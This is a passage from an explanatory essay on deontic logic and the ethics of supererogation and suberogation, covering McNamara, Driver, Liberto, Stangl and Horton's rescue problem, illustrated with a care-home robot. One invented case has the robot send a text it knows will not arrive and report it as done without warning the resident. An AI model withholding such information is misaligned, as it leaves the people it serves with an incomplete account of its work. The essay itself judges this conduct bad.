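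McNamara sketches one way to generate both the line and the ranking from two orderings. The first might rank worlds by justice, with only the most just counting as acceptable. The second might rank equally just worlds by social welfare. For the robot, the first could depend on whether it tells the resident about lunch, and the second on how well it does so. A long chat that left out the news about lunch would then rank below a bare text that included it, however much the resident enjoyed the chat.

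The same idea would let a designer rank failures. Suppose that the robot cannot reach the resident, but could leave a message with a neighbour who may forget to pass it on. If leaving the message does not fulfil the robot's duty, every option is unacceptable. The formal version of DWE rules out such a case, since it assumes that some world is always acceptable, and it has no ranking for unacceptable worlds. With the two orderings, leaving the message could rank above doing nothing. McNamara has not yet worked out the formal details, and a designer would still have to supply both orderings.

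### Conflicts, fallbacks and a paradox

DWE also assumes that duties never conflict, as the title of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* indicates. In McNamara's survey, OB means "overridingly obligatory", so a duty counts only if it overrides any duty it conflicts with. If another resident falls just as the robot is about to deliver its message, someone has to decide which duty takes priority before DWE applies.

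A weaker version of the logic relaxes part of this assumption by allowing two acceptable worlds to be incomparable. Suppose a visit is warmer and a call is more private, but neither is better overall and they are not equally good. If both rank above the text, the weaker logic implies that the robot ought to visit and also that it ought not to. The weaker logic therefore allows recommendations to conflict, though it still rules out conflicts between duties.

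DWE also lacks an operator for conditional advice about second-best options. For example, if the robot is not going to visit, it presumably ought to phone rather than text. It would need this advice if its route to the resident's room were blocked. McNamara has begun to develop an extension that includes such an operator.

DWE also implies, paradoxically, that if one thing is beyond the call and another is forbidden, doing *one or the other* is beyond the call. For example, "the robot visits her or tells nobody" counts as beyond the call because it is true in the acceptable worlds where the robot visits and false in the lowest acceptable ones, where it texts. Yet the robot could also make it true by telling nobody, which is forbidden. McNamara's own example is a person who either rescues a child from a fire or fans the flames.

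He suggests two repairs. One is to give up the principle that if *p* is permitted, so is anything that *p* entails, such as "*p* or *q*". The other is to require that something beyond the call also be good, in a sense that does not carry over from *p* to "*p* or *q*". Until a repair is made, a designer should apply the label only to specific actions, such as "phones her", and check separately that the robot is doing its duty.

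DWE has no operator for action either. OB*p* means roughly that the robot is obliged to be such that *p*, whether or not the robot itself brings *p* about. If the duty is only that the resident should know about lunch, a nurse who mentions lunch to the resident fulfills the duty for the robot. McNamara regards this as realistic, since a friend can pay your debt. But a designer who wants the robot itself to deliver the message has to write that into *p*.

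Finally, DWE has no operator for praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account calls anything permitted that the minimum excludes "supererogatory". In *Praise, Blame, Obligation, and DWE*, McNamara calls the same formula "beyond the call", a label that leaves open whether the act deserves praise.

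## Adding praise and blame to the logic

McNamara renamed his formula from "supererogatory" to "beyond the call" between the 2006 and 2010 versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of DWE. He explains that the old name was a problem because the usual definition of supererogation mentions praise and blame.

He calls the usual definition the *classical analysis*. An act is supererogatory for a person if:

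1. it is optional,
2. she would be praiseworthy for doing it, and
3. she would not be blameworthy for leaving it undone.

Swapping praise and blame in the definition of supererogation gives the classical analysis of suberogation, in which the act is optional, blameworthy to do and not praiseworthy to leave undone. The second and third conditions in each definition are aretaic (about praise and blame) and need their own logic.

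### Ranking what reflects well on an agent

McNamara's framework for appraising agents ranks statements by how well they reflect on a particular person. Writing *p* ≥ *q* means that *p* reflects at least as well on her as *q* does. The ranking is transitive, and it covers only statements consistent with her abilities.

A ranking alone does not show where praise ends and blame begins, so the framework needs a neutral point. McNamara uses the tautology, written ⊤, which stands for any logical truth, such as "either she visits or she doesn't". If anything reflects neither well nor badly on a person, a logical truth does. The other terms follow:

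- *p* is praiseworthy (PW*p*) if *p* ranks above ⊤.
- *p* is blameworthy (BW*p*) if *p* ranks below ⊤.
- *p* is neutral if *p* ranks level with ⊤.

A statement can be neutral when its opposite is not. For example, doing something wonderful at this moment would be praiseworthy, but failing to do it may be neutral.

Whether a robot can deserve praise is disputed, so suppose a human care assistant has to tell the resident about lunch. "She visits the resident" may rank above ⊤ if she goes because she worries the resident will be confused. It ranks below ⊤ if she goes to read the resident's private letters. The framework can represent this difference because each possible world has its own ranking, and her motives may differ between worlds.

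This ranking is independent of DWE's, which ranks acceptable worlds by how much good the agent does in them. The man who carries an infant out of a fire to reach some bomb plans does well on DWE's scale and badly on this one.

The classical analysis also has to assume that *p* and its opposite are never both praiseworthy or both blameworthy, all things considered, and that any two statements in the ranking are comparable. McNamara is less sure of the second assumption, because an act might mix good and bad elements so different in kind that it does not rank above, below or level with ⊤.

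### Twenty-one positions

Doing an act can be praiseworthy, neutral or blameworthy, and so can leaving it undone. That makes nine combinations, and the first assumption removes two of them. Each of the remaining seven can apply to an act that is required, optional or forbidden, which gives 21 positions.

Some of these look impossible. Two principles that many philosophers take for granted would exclude six of them:

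- Principle A: whatever is praiseworthy is permitted.
- Principle B: whatever is blameworthy is not required.

The letters in the table mark the positions that each principle excludes, and a dash marks a position that is compatible with both.

| Doing it | Leaving it undone | If required | If optional | If forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praiseworthy | Neutral | – | Supererogatory | A |
| Praiseworthy | Blameworthy | – | Quasi-supererogatory | A, B |
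| Neutral | Blameworthy | – | Leaving it undone is suberogatory | B |
| Neutral | Neutral | – | Fully indifferent | – |
| Neutral | Praiseworthy | A | Leaving it undone is supererogatory | – |
| Blameworthy | Neutral | B | Suberogatory | – |
| Blameworthy | Praiseworthy | A, B | Quasi-suberogatory | – |

The philosopher Gregory Mellema proposed the two "quasi" categories. A quasi-supererogatory act is optional and praiseworthy to do, but blameworthy to leave undone. McNamara suggests that returning a favour might be an example. Jack does Jill a favour, asking nothing in return, and she later has a chance to help him at some inconvenience to herself. She is free to decline, but she might deserve praise for helping and blame for refusing. Her refusal would then be quasi-suberogatory, since a quasi-suberogatory act is always the omission of a quasi-supererogatory one.

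Driver's window seat may be another example. If you deserve blame for taking the seat and praise for giving it up, then taking it is quasi-suberogatory on these definitions, not suberogatory. In *Do We Need to Make Room for Quasi-Supererogation?*, Archer argues that such cases don't call for new categories. He holds that Mellema's examples show only that omitting a supererogatory act can be blameworthy. On that view, the third condition of the classical analysis is mistaken, and the first two rows of the "optional" column should share a name.

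Stronger principles rule out more of the 21 positions in the table. McNamara reads Pybus as roughly endorsing the principle that whatever is praiseworthy is required. This would eliminate supererogation and both quasi categories, leaving suberogation and full indifference as the only kinds of optional act. Adding that whatever is blameworthy is forbidden would eliminate suberogation as well. Adding the converses, that whatever is required is praiseworthy and whatever is forbidden is blameworthy, would leave only three positions. These match the threefold classification that Urmson attacked, with praise and blame added.

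McNamara objects that praiseworthy acts can't all be required. A rescuer may be able to save either of two children but not both. Saving either one would be praiseworthy, but she can't be required to save each of them. Pybus can reply that the duty she defended was to be a certain kind of person, not to perform every admirable act. But fulfilling a duty isn't always praiseworthy either, since few people deserve praise for not committing murder.

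### Praise for a forbidden act

Principle A seems harder to doubt, but McNamara offers a counterexample. A single parent gives a large sum to a charity for stray cats. Unknown to him, a stock-market crash has just wiped out his savings, and his children will need all the money he has left, so he is required not to give it away. Yet he could not be blamed for his ignorance, and he meant well, so McNamara judges him praiseworthy for the gift, all things considered. The gift belongs in the top right-hand cell of the table. McNamara's counterexample to Principle B is a person who selfishly refuses to help a friend, not knowing that duty requires the refusal.

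The argument assumes that people can have duties they don't know about. In support, McNamara imagines a friend who has heard the news and tells the parent that he can't do that, because the market has crashed. The friend's statement seems true when it is made, but it would be false if the duty began only when the parent learned of the crash.

Someone who thinks duty depends on the agent's beliefs could reply that the gift was permitted, so Principle A still holds. The logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen allows both readings, with one "ought" based on the facts and another on the agent's beliefs. But a designer who uses only the fact-based reading should not build Principle A into a machine, because the machine would wrongly infer from the parent's good intentions that his gift was permitted.

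McNamara suspects that Principle A appeals to people because they confuse it with a similar principle about acts that are *good*. Calling an act good need not involve the agent's motives, so a close link between goodness and permission is easier to defend.

The donor example also shows why the classical analysis must include "optional". McNamara notes that philosophers often shorten the definition to "praiseworthy, but not obligatory". The gift to the charity fits this shorter definition even though it was forbidden.

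### Praise for doing the minimum

The full version has a different fault, which McNamara demonstrates with a soldier guarding a camp. She can defend it from either of two positions. The second is slightly safer for her but slightly riskier for the camp, and her group has agreed that whoever is on guard may choose either. When the enemy attacks in overwhelming force, she takes the second position and holds it, facing almost certain death.

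Her act meets all three conditions:

1. Holding the second position is optional, because she may hold the first instead.
2. It is praiseworthy, because she stays when she could run, hide or play dead, as many people would.
3. Not holding it is not blameworthy in itself. Otherwise she would deserve blame for taking the first position, which is the better thing to do.

The classical analysis therefore counts her act as supererogatory. But she is forbidden to run, hide or play dead, so holding the second position is the least she may do, and it does not go beyond her duty, however brave she is.

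A critic might object that nobody can have a duty to face almost certain death, in which case the agent may retreat, and holding either position goes beyond the call of duty. The argument would still work with a less extreme case, because it needs only a duty that is hard to fulfil and that the agent can fulfil in a better or a worse way. For example, a care assistant with a severe migraine might deserve some praise for making herself text the resident about lunch, even though the text was the minimum and she could have phoned or visited.

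Chisholm's definition had a similar fault, since it counted the robot's text as supererogatory. With the praise condition, the problem doesn't arise in most everyday cases, because people seldom deserve praise for doing the minimum, but it still arises when the minimum is hard enough that doing it deserves praise.

McNamara shows that the obvious remedy, adding that the act must not be *part of* the minimum (¬MI*p*), is too weak. Suppose two fallback positions are equally good in every morally relevant respect, and the soldier can hold only one. The minimum does not involve holding the left-hand one, because she could hold the right-hand one instead. Holding the left-hand one would therefore count as supererogatory, even though it is only a way of doing the minimum.

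The minimum has to *exclude* the act (MI¬*p*), so that the act is not among the ways of doing the least she may. A permitted act of that kind is beyond the call, so the revised definition is short:

- *p* is supererogatory if *p* is beyond the call, praiseworthy to do and not blameworthy to leave undone: BC*p* & PW*p* & ¬BW¬*p*.

An act beyond the call is always optional, so the definition no longer needs a separate condition for that. The soldier's act passes the new test at the first position but not at either fallback position.

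The mirror image uses the maximum:

- *p* is suberogatory if *p* is permissibly suboptimal, blameworthy to do and not praiseworthy to leave undone: PS*p* & BW*p* & ¬PW¬*p*.

McNamara points out that the prefixes "super" and "sub" cannot refer to the same line, because doing less than the minimum is always forbidden. Supererogatory acts lie above the minimum, and suberogatory acts lie below the maximum. Many acts between the two are admirable. In one of his examples, a passing mailwoman risks her life to save one child from a burning house, though at even greater risk she could have saved twins on the other side. Her rescue is permissibly suboptimal, but nobody would call it suberogatory.

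In DWE, "the robot visits her or tells nobody" counts as beyond the call. The praise condition in the revised definition of supererogation does not reliably prevent this, because the framework has no rule for ranking "*p* or *q*" from the ranks of *p* and *q*. To fix the problem, McNamara's paper in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023) ranks all worlds, including the unacceptable ones, and introduces stronger operators on which an act goes beyond the minimum only if *every* world containing it is better than the permissible minimum. "Visits her or tells nobody" fails this test, since telling nobody is worse than texting. But "visits her" also fails if the model includes a world where the robot visits the resident and knocks her over. A designer using the stronger test would need to describe actions in enough detail to exclude such accidents.

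### Whether praise belongs in the definition

Archer rejects both the classical analysis and the revision. In *Are Acts of Supererogation Always Praiseworthy?* he argues that "supererogatory" should simply mean "beyond the call of duty". He imagines Jane, a candidate for mayor, who runs into a burning building and saves a child only to win votes. He also imagines Louise, who tries to move money between her own accounts to buy an expensive car but sends it to a famine charity by mistake. Neither deserves praise. McNamara would conclude that their acts are not supererogatory, whereas Archer concludes that supererogatory acts need not be praiseworthy.

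The disagreement is partly about terminology. McNamara treats "supererogation" as a technical term that philosophers are free to define. Archer replies that theologians used it long before philosophers did, for acts beyond what God commands, and that many philosophers still define it without mentioning praise. His more substantial argument is that people can do their duty without deserving praise, and can do wrong without deserving blame if they have an excuse. If "required" and "forbidden" do not depend on the agent's motives, it would be odd for "supererogatory" to depend on them.

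Calling Jane's rescue supererogatory does sound strange, and Archer attributes this to how people use such remarks. When someone calls a past act supererogatory, listeners usually want to know how to respond to the person who did it, so they take the speaker to be recommending praise, even if praise isn't part of the word's meaning.

A formal system can accommodate either usage, because "beyond the call" and "praiseworthy" are separate operators. Separating them is more open to challenge because, as Archer acknowledges, some theories make the rightness of an act depend on its motives. On the philosopher Michael Slote's theory, for example, Jane's rescue would be wrong and so could not go beyond duty. Two independent rankings would then misrepresent the case.

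### What a machine would have to represent

A machine can identify which acts are beyond the call or permissibly suboptimal without information about anyone's motives. It needs a set of acceptable options and a ranking of them. McNamara argues that an agent deciding what to do, or advising someone else, normally needs only this kind of information.

Software that appraised the conduct of care staff would need more information to call their acts supererogatory or suberogatory. It would have to record why an assistant visited the resident, since she might have gone out of concern or to read the letters. It would also have to record what she intended, or it would praise Louise for her mistake. As the donor's case shows, it would have to store her beliefs separately from the facts. Those beliefs would have to include what she thought her duty was, since McNamara's Pharisee handed over an extra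 pound of wheat only because he misremembered what he owed. The software would also have to record how difficult the act was, or the assistant with the migraine would get no more credit than a colleague who sent the same text in good health.

The condition about leaving the act undone is harder to apply, because it concerns something that did not happen. If the assistant had not visited, she might have been helping another resident who had fallen or avoiding someone she disliked. Only the second reason would likely earn her blame. The software would have to assume a reason for the omission before it could determine whether the visit was supererogatory.

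The framework doesn't specify how to turn any of this information into a ranking. Even if a log recorded that an assistant visited the resident at 11:40, and why, the designer would still have to write the rule that places the visit above, below or level with ⊤. McNamara left a fuller combination of the framework with DWE to later work.

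## Whether a permitted act can be bad

Defining suberogation does not show that any act fits the definition. Julia Driver argues for the category by giving examples and claiming that no other category describes them as well.

### Driver's cases

Driver calls a situation morally charged when the agent has no neutral option, as with the train passenger whose choice of the window seat would separate a couple. Most chances to do good do include a neutral option. Someone who doesn't give blood this afternoon, for example, has usually done nothing bad.

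Driver's second kind of case is the owed favour, which Atkins and Nance illustrate with a friend who once helped you move to a new apartment and is now moving herself. It seems too strong to say you are obliged to help, since her help came with no requirement to return it. But refusing when you have nothing else to do still seems bad.

Driver's most contested example is a healthy woman who ends several pregnancies only because each would be inconvenient. Driver suggests that a fetus may have value even if it has no rights, in which case the abortions could be bad even though the woman is entitled to them. Atkins and Nance hesitate to agree because they doubt that a fetus has such value independently of the woman's attitude towards it.

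In several of these cases, people insist on their rights when the balance of moral reasons is against doing so. In a later lecture, *Blame and the Suberogatory*, Driver explains such cases by distinguishing demands from normative expectations, and holds that suberogatory acts violate only the expectations. Your friend can't demand that you carry her boxes, but she may fairly expect it of you, even if she doesn't think you will.

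Owed favours pose a puzzle. If helping is a favour, it seems not to be required, but if you owe it, it seems to be required. McNamara points out that suberogation offers one solution, since you might deserve blame for refusing something that was never your duty. His logic DWE offers another, which doesn't mention blame, by allowing that you ought to return the favour but don't have to. A critic of suberogation can accept the second solution without judging that refusing is bad. Driver needs that further judgment, and not merely the judgment that refusing is less good than helping.

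### Neighbouring categories

The judgment that a permitted act is bad separates suberogation from permissible suboptimality. McNamara's mailwoman, who saves one child when she could have saved twins at still greater risk, does less than the best but nothing bad. Even someone who does the bare minimum can be blameless. McNamara also imagines a passer-by who believes, mistakenly but through no fault of his own, that any rescue attempt would fail, and who conscientiously directs the fire crew to the house instead.

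*Morality Within the Realm of the Morally Permissible* (Harman 2015) describes a category between the merely suboptimal and the suberogatory, the "morally permissible moral mistake". Such an act is not wrong, but all things considered the agent should not do it, because the moral reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it. In Harman's example, a mechanic named Hannah repairs the car of a woman who is escaping domestic abuse with her three children. The woman can pay, but she would have to give up a night in a motel and drive longer days. Hannah is permitted to charge her but correctly concludes that she shouldn't.

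Not every suboptimal act is a mistake of this kind. Harman describes a woman on her way to her deportation hearing who sees a man trip and fall, though he isn't seriously hurt. Stopping would be morally better, but it might get her deported, so she should keep going. A mistake of Harman's kind also need not be suberogatory, because her definition doesn't mention blame. If Hannah charged her usual price, she would be doing something she shouldn't, but blaming her would be harsh.

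Excused wrongdoing is the reverse of suberogation, in which an act breaks no duty but still deserves blame. Suppose a colleague gives a care assistant the wrong time for lunch, and the assistant passes it on to a resident. If she was required to give the right time, she has failed in her duty, but her excuse means she deserves no blame. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, quoted in *Moreau on Discrimination and Wrong*, holds that any wrong act is of a kind that would be blameworthy if done without excuse. This view is compatible with the assistant's case and with suberogation, because it leaves open whether acts that are not wrong can be blameworthy.

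Mere rudeness is harder to separate from suberogation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lingering at a restaurant table while others wait, which it describes as inconsiderate rather than immoral. If all the examples were like this, suberogation might exist but would hardly matter. Ingratitude is a more serious example, and some philosophers treat it as typically suberogatory. But a long tradition regards it as a grave sin, and Hobbes thought gratitude was a natural duty. Defenders of the category therefore have to show that their examples are serious enough to be moral matters without being breaches of duty.

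### Does blame imply a prohibition?

One objection would rule out suberogation without examining any cases:

1. Suberogatory acts are blameworthy.
2. Whatever is blameworthy is forbidden.
3. So suberogatory acts are forbidden.

Suberogatory acts are, by definition, bad but permitted. If every bad act is forbidden, there can't be any suberogatory acts. McNamara suspects that this premise explains why even many philosophers who accept supererogation reject suberogation.

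His counterexample is a variant of the case of the single parent whose savings have vanished in a stock-market crash. A good friend who has helped the parent before needs $20. The parent doesn't know about the crash and thinks he can easily spare the money, but he refuses for the most selfish and callous reasons. The crash has made it his duty to refuse, so he is blameworthy for an act that was not only permitted but required.

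If this is right, the second premise is false, but the refusal isn't suberogatory, because a suberogatory act has to be optional. Like the parent's gift to charity, the case assumes that people can have duties they don't know about. Someone who rejects that assumption can revise the premise to "whatever is blameworthy is forbidden, given what the agent believes". The parent believed he could spare the money. If his beliefs made it his duty to help, the revised premise still holds. If they didn't, he only refused a favour, and the crash adds nothing to Driver's examples.

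Driver discusses two other ways to defend the link between blame and wrongness, and finds both inadequate. One is to say that suberogatory acts are bad but deserve only moral criticism, which is milder than blame. This would threaten definitions of suberogation that mention blame, but her original definition doesn't mention it. The other is to say that the acts are wrong, but people sometimes have a right to do wrong.

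### Wrongs that nobody may prevent

Hallie Liberto developed a view of the second kind in "Denying the Suberogatory" (2012), and Atkins and Nance describe her view in order to answer it. Liberto thinks Driver's mistake is to assume that forbidden acts always violate someone's rights. Letting a toddler drown to save an expensive suit is forbidden, but on Liberto's view it violates nobody's rights. The same goes for insulting a child about his weight. She calls such acts "mere wrongs". Other people have a moral reason to prevent a violation of rights, but they may have none to prevent a mere wrong, and they have a reason not to interfere with one.

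Liberto argues that, with this category available, every one of Driver's cases is either neutral or forbidden once someone fills in the details. If the couple on the train announce that these are their last hours together before one of them goes to war, taking the window seat is clearly a mere wrong.

Atkins and Nance reply that an act isn't forbidden in any ordinary sense if there is no reason to stop people from doing it. They also give a parallel argument against supererogation. They define a "mere duty" as an obligatory act that there may be no reason to compel anyone to do. Urmson's soldier could then have had a mere duty to throw himself on the grenade, and every other supererogatory act could be reclassified in the same way. Atkins and Nance don't accept this argument, but they think it is as good as Liberto's, so we should accept both categories or neither.

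The parallel is awkward for Liberto, who did not mean to deny supererogation, but it would not trouble Pybus. The first reply is less secure. As Atkins and Nance admit, nobody in this debate has specified what counts as preventing an act, which could be anything from offering a reward to breaking someone's legs. A fellow passenger may have a reason to ask you to change seats but no reason to drag you out of yours. The same is true of many minor wrongs, such as breaking a promise to meet someone for coffee. So whether others may step in is a poor test of whether an act is forbidden.

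Culak (2025), in *The Suberogatory as Bad Character*, defends the category differently, by separating an act's classification as suberogatory from the conditions that make it permissible. He also describes "sub-aretaic" traits, the traits of people disposed to get away with bad acts that stop just short of the forbidden. He does not count these traits as virtues, vices, or weakness of will.

### What people say about such cases

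The Stanford Encyclopedia calls suberogation an "artificially invented category", citing criticism by the philosophers David Heyd and Gregory Mellema. Experiments by Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, suggest that it is less artificial. In the first experiment, 311 people read short stories adapted from Driver. The characters included an airline passenger who won't change seats for two newlyweds and a man who mows his lawn early on a Sunday, knowing it will probably wake the neighbours. Participants rated each act on two 100-point scales, one from bad to good and one from impermissible to permissible.

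On average, participants rated the suberogatory acts 17 points towards "bad" and 9 points towards "permissible", measured from the mean of all the ratings. When a second group rated the acts as right or wrong, the averages were 8 points towards "wrong" and 13 towards "permissible". In later experiments meant to explain these ratings, judgments about whether the person had a right to act that way predicted ratings of permissibility but not of wrongness, while judgments about whether a good or a bad person would do such a thing predicted ratings of wrongness but not of permissibility. Participants blamed the person in two of the experiments and were unsure in a third.

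These averages are modest, and they could partly reflect disagreement between people who thought an act was forbidden and people who saw nothing wrong with it. They also fit Liberto's view about as well as Driver's. If participants called an act permissible because the agent had a right to do it, they may have meant that it was wrong but that nobody should interfere.

### Could the vilest act be permitted?

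Another objection starts from the idea that suberogation is the mirror image of supererogation. A supererogatory act can deserve the highest praise and still be optional, so a suberogatory act could deserve the most severe blame and still be permitted. No sensible morality would permit such an act, so on this view there is no suberogation.

McNamara has two replies. First, the symmetry lies in the definitions, which exchange praise for blame and don't mention degrees. They would stay the same if all supererogatory acts happened to be small favours and all suberogatory acts were minor. Second, he denies that severe blame implies a prohibition, since the callous parent might be extremely blameworthy for refusing, even though duty required the refusal.

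The first reply is enough to defeat the objection, and it is easier to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that goodness is open-ended in a way that badness isn't, because extremely bad acts are what morality mainly exists to prohibit. That would explain why nobody has found a convincing example of a villainous act that is permitted, and it is compatible with some petty acts being permitted. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, using a notion of moral expectation like Driver's, describe a further asymmetry in which doing what others morally expect of you earns no praise but failing to do it can earn blame.

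A defender who argues this way still has to explain what separates petty acts from villainous ones. Driver's appeal to rights doesn't provide the limit, because people can exercise their rights in very harmful ways. In one story that Murray and colleagues used, a landowner refuses to share his well with a town that will run out of water in days.

### Missing the target of a virtue

In Rebecca Stangl's 2020 book, an act is suberogatory if it misses the target of a relevant virtue but is not vicious overall. She borrows an example from Chisholm in which a waiter brings a diner the wrong dessert and then exchanges it. The diner forgets to thank him, which is a trivial case of suberogation, and then complains to the manager, which is another. The diner has a right to complain, but it is a bad thing to do. Stangl also asks whether the complaint would amount to cruelty if the waiter lost his job.

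*Neither Heroes Nor Saints* (2024), a review of the book in the journal *Mind*, objects that cruelty is the wrong standard, because the diner has lesser vices: he is inconsiderate, harsh and grasping. The reviewer can't think of any way to miss the target of a virtue for which there is no vice term. Even gossiping and whining, which look harmless on any one occasion, are bad for people who make a habit of them.

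The reviewer also discusses Driver's example of Roger, who could donate a kidney to his brother. In one version, Stangl judges Roger's refusal suberogatory because of the risks and burdens of donating. The reviewer replies that virtues are needed most when the stakes are high, so refusing is vicious if wise people would judge the sacrifice necessary.

This is a serious problem for Stangl, because her account relies on the absence of overall vice to distinguish suberogatory acts from worse ones. It is less of a problem for Driver. Calling the diner's complaint "petty" implies that it is bad, which she would accept, but not that anybody was entitled to demand that he keep quiet.

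### Three things a robot might do

Driver's wording is easier to apply to machines because we can ask whether an act is bad to do without first deciding whether a robot can deserve blame. We test the category with three invented cases about the care-home robot.

A passenger on a train is permitted to keep her seat because she has a right to it and wants to sit there. If a robot takes the last seat on a care home's minibus, its permission to sit has to be based on someone else's interests, unless it has comforts of its own to protect. When a frail visitor is standing and the robot could stand just as safely, it is hard to see what would make sitting permissible. But if the robot is carrying the residents' hot soup and might spill some when the bus brakes, their interests could justify keeping the seat.

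In the second case, a resident asks when lunch is, and the robot answers "One" and rolls away. This is fine if the robot has thirty residents to inform before noon. If it has nothing else to do and the resident is plainly anxious about the change, the robot still fulfils its duty to tell her, but it treats her poorly.

In the third case, the resident asks the robot to text her daughter about the new lunchtime. The robot has information that the daughter's phone will be off until evening. It sends the text and reports that it has done so, but doesn't mention the phone. The resident can't complain that it disobeyed her, but she could fairly have expected a warning.

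| Act | Circumstances | Permitted? | Bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the last seat | Nobody else wants it | Yes | No |
| Takes the last seat | A frail visitor has to stand, and the robot has no need to sit | Probably not | Yes |
| Takes the last seat | Nobody else wants it, but the home bans robots from seats | Not by the home's rules | No |
| Answers curtly | Many residents are waiting | Yes | No |
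| Answers curtly | It has time, and she is anxious | Yes | Yes |
| Sends the useless text in silence | Its task is only to carry out requests | Arguably | Yes |
| Sends the useless text in silence | Its task includes passing on relevant information | No | Yes |

The curt answer to the anxious resident is the clearest example of something permitted and bad. The useless text is a more doubtful example, because a warning would have taken almost no effort, and a critic could say that limiting the robot's task doesn't make its silence acceptable. Liberto's advice to look at the details is useful here, since small changes in circumstances move the same behaviour from one category to another. A designer therefore can't give "answers curtly" a fixed label that will be right every time.

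The reviewer's point about gossip also applies to curt answers. One brusque reply hardly matters, but if the robot stores each one simply as "allowed", it could speak to every resident that way for a year without anything amiss appearing in its log. Staff would have to learn of the habit from complaints before they could correct it.

Storing a bad but permitted act as "forbidden" causes different problems. On a busy morning, a robot that treats every prohibition as absolute might fail in its actual duty to inform residents because it has no time to tell them all politely. If Atkins and Nance are right that there is always some reason to prevent a forbidden act, a supervising program would also have a reason to interrupt a brusque but useful answer. And if the label covered carrying out requests that won't achieve their purpose, the robot would have to refuse to send a resident's text to her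 daughter, when it only needed to tell her that her daughter's phone was off.

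## Why a single score is not enough

A simpler design than DWE would give each act one number and set one threshold. The care-home robot could keep its earlier values, from 0 for telling nobody to 3 for a visit, with the threshold at 1, the value of a text. Anything below the threshold would be forbidden, and anything above it would go beyond duty. This classifies all four options correctly, but it gives no reason for setting the threshold at 1 rather than 3. A designer therefore can't tell where the threshold should be when the options change.

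### Why the best act is not always a duty

The *paradox of supererogation* is the puzzle of why an act isn't required if it is the best thing an agent can do. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, traces the puzzle to the compelling principle that an option is obligatory if there is more reason to choose it than to choose any alternative.

*Must We Be Perfect?* defends perfectionism, the view that the best possible action is always obligatory, so no act can go beyond duty. Several acts can still tie for best, and acts that fall short can be better or worse than one another. The paper coins the word "subobligation" for good acts that fall short of duty, such as giving to a decent charity when a far more effective one is available. Perfectionism is also compatible with many views about blame. A perfectionist can say that Urmson's soldier had a duty to jump on the grenade but would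 not have deserved blame for staying where he was. On this view, the robot must visit the resident, and sending a text is fairly good but falls short of its duty.

The paper's first argument is that the main ethical theories have little room for supererogation. Utilitarianism requires the act with the best results, so no act can be better than the required one. On a common reading of Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, so an act that no duty demands can't have superior worth. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which defines wrongness by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, does leave room, but its defenders would have to add an account of what makes one permitted act better than another. Belief in supererogation therefore depends mainly on intuitions about cases, and the paper holds that other evidence undercuts these. Its last argument is that a theory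 is simpler if the best act is always the required one.

The survey of theories is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already hold one of them. The utilitarian argument assumes that people must always maximise good results, which believers in supererogation deny. The paper also considers a rule that people should give 20 per cent of their income to charity, and concludes that a strict rule-follower who gave more would do wrong. A rule of giving *at least* 20 per cent would not have this consequence. Simplicity is an advantage, but it has to be weighed against the theory's implications, which are hardest to accept when the best act would ruin the person who did it.

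### Reasons that require and reasons that justify

The main reply to perfectionism is that the best act can require too great a sacrifice from the agent to be a duty. Subtracting the sacrifice from the good done doesn't capture this in a single score, because no value for the sacrifice makes the act both optional and better than not doing it. Suppose saving a child from a collapsing building counts for 5, and the rescuer would lose both arms. If losing her arms counts for 10, the rescue has a net score of −5 and is a mistake. If it counts for 3, the net score is 2, and by the principle behind the paradox she must go in. If it counts for exactly 5, the rescue is optional but no better than staying outside.

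Several philosophers have therefore separated two roles a reason can play. Knoks and Streit explain in *Beyond reasons and obligations* that Joshua Gert distinguishes a reason's *requiring* strength, which exposes people to criticism if they ignore the reason, from its *justifying* strength, which gives them an answer to criticism. The child's danger has both. The loss of the rescuer's arms has only justifying strength. She can cite it if she stays outside, but nobody could criticise her for disregarding it and going in.

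Muñoz describes two ways of turning this into a rule. In the first, which he associates with Michael Slote and with Douglas Portmore's 2011 work, an act is obligatory only if the moral reasons for it outweigh the combined moral and non-moral reasons for each alternative. In effect, this ranks acts twice, once by moral reasons alone and once by all reasons. The rescue comes first in the moral ranking, but the rescuer's non-moral reason to keep her arms stops it from being a duty. One drawback is that the rescue is then only *morally* better, not better overall.

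Muñoz prefers to keep one kind of reason and add *prerogatives*, which can justify an act but never count in its favour. He compares an act with each alternative separately. The act is wrong if the reasons for any alternative outweigh the act's own reasons and prerogatives combined. Otherwise it is permitted.

### Nobody, one child or both

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton published a problem that shows why the two scales have to stay separate. Two children are in deadly danger. A rescuer can do nothing, save one child and lose both her arms, or save both children and lose both her arms. She is allowed to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. If she could save only one child, doing so would be heroic. But when she can save both with the same sacrifice, it seems wrong to save one and leave the other to die.

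| What the rescuer can do | Save nobody | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody or one | Permitted | Permitted | Not possible |
| Save nobody, one or both | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted |

Fixed scores and a fixed threshold cannot give these verdicts, because saving one child would have the same score in both rows and so would be permitted in both or forbidden in both. Using a different threshold in each situation doesn't help either. Saving one child is better than saving nobody, so any threshold low enough to permit saving nobody also permits saving one.

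Muñoz's test gives the right verdicts with the following illustrative weights:

| Option | Reasons | Prerogatives | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Saving nobody is permitted because neither the 5 for saving one child nor the 10 for saving both outweighs its combined 11. Saving one is wrong when both can be saved, because the 10 for saving both outweighs its 5. If saving both is not an option, saving one is permitted with the same weights, because the reasons for saving nobody, the only alternative, weigh just 1.

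On this account, a wrong act (saving one child) can be better than a permitted one (saving nobody). Horton worried about a related result. He found it plausible that if one act is permitted and another is wrong, we ought to do the permitted one rather than the wrong one, which would imply that the rescuer ought to save nobody rather than save only one. By that reasoning, a rescuer who dislikes one of the children and will sacrifice his arms only to save the other ought to let both die.

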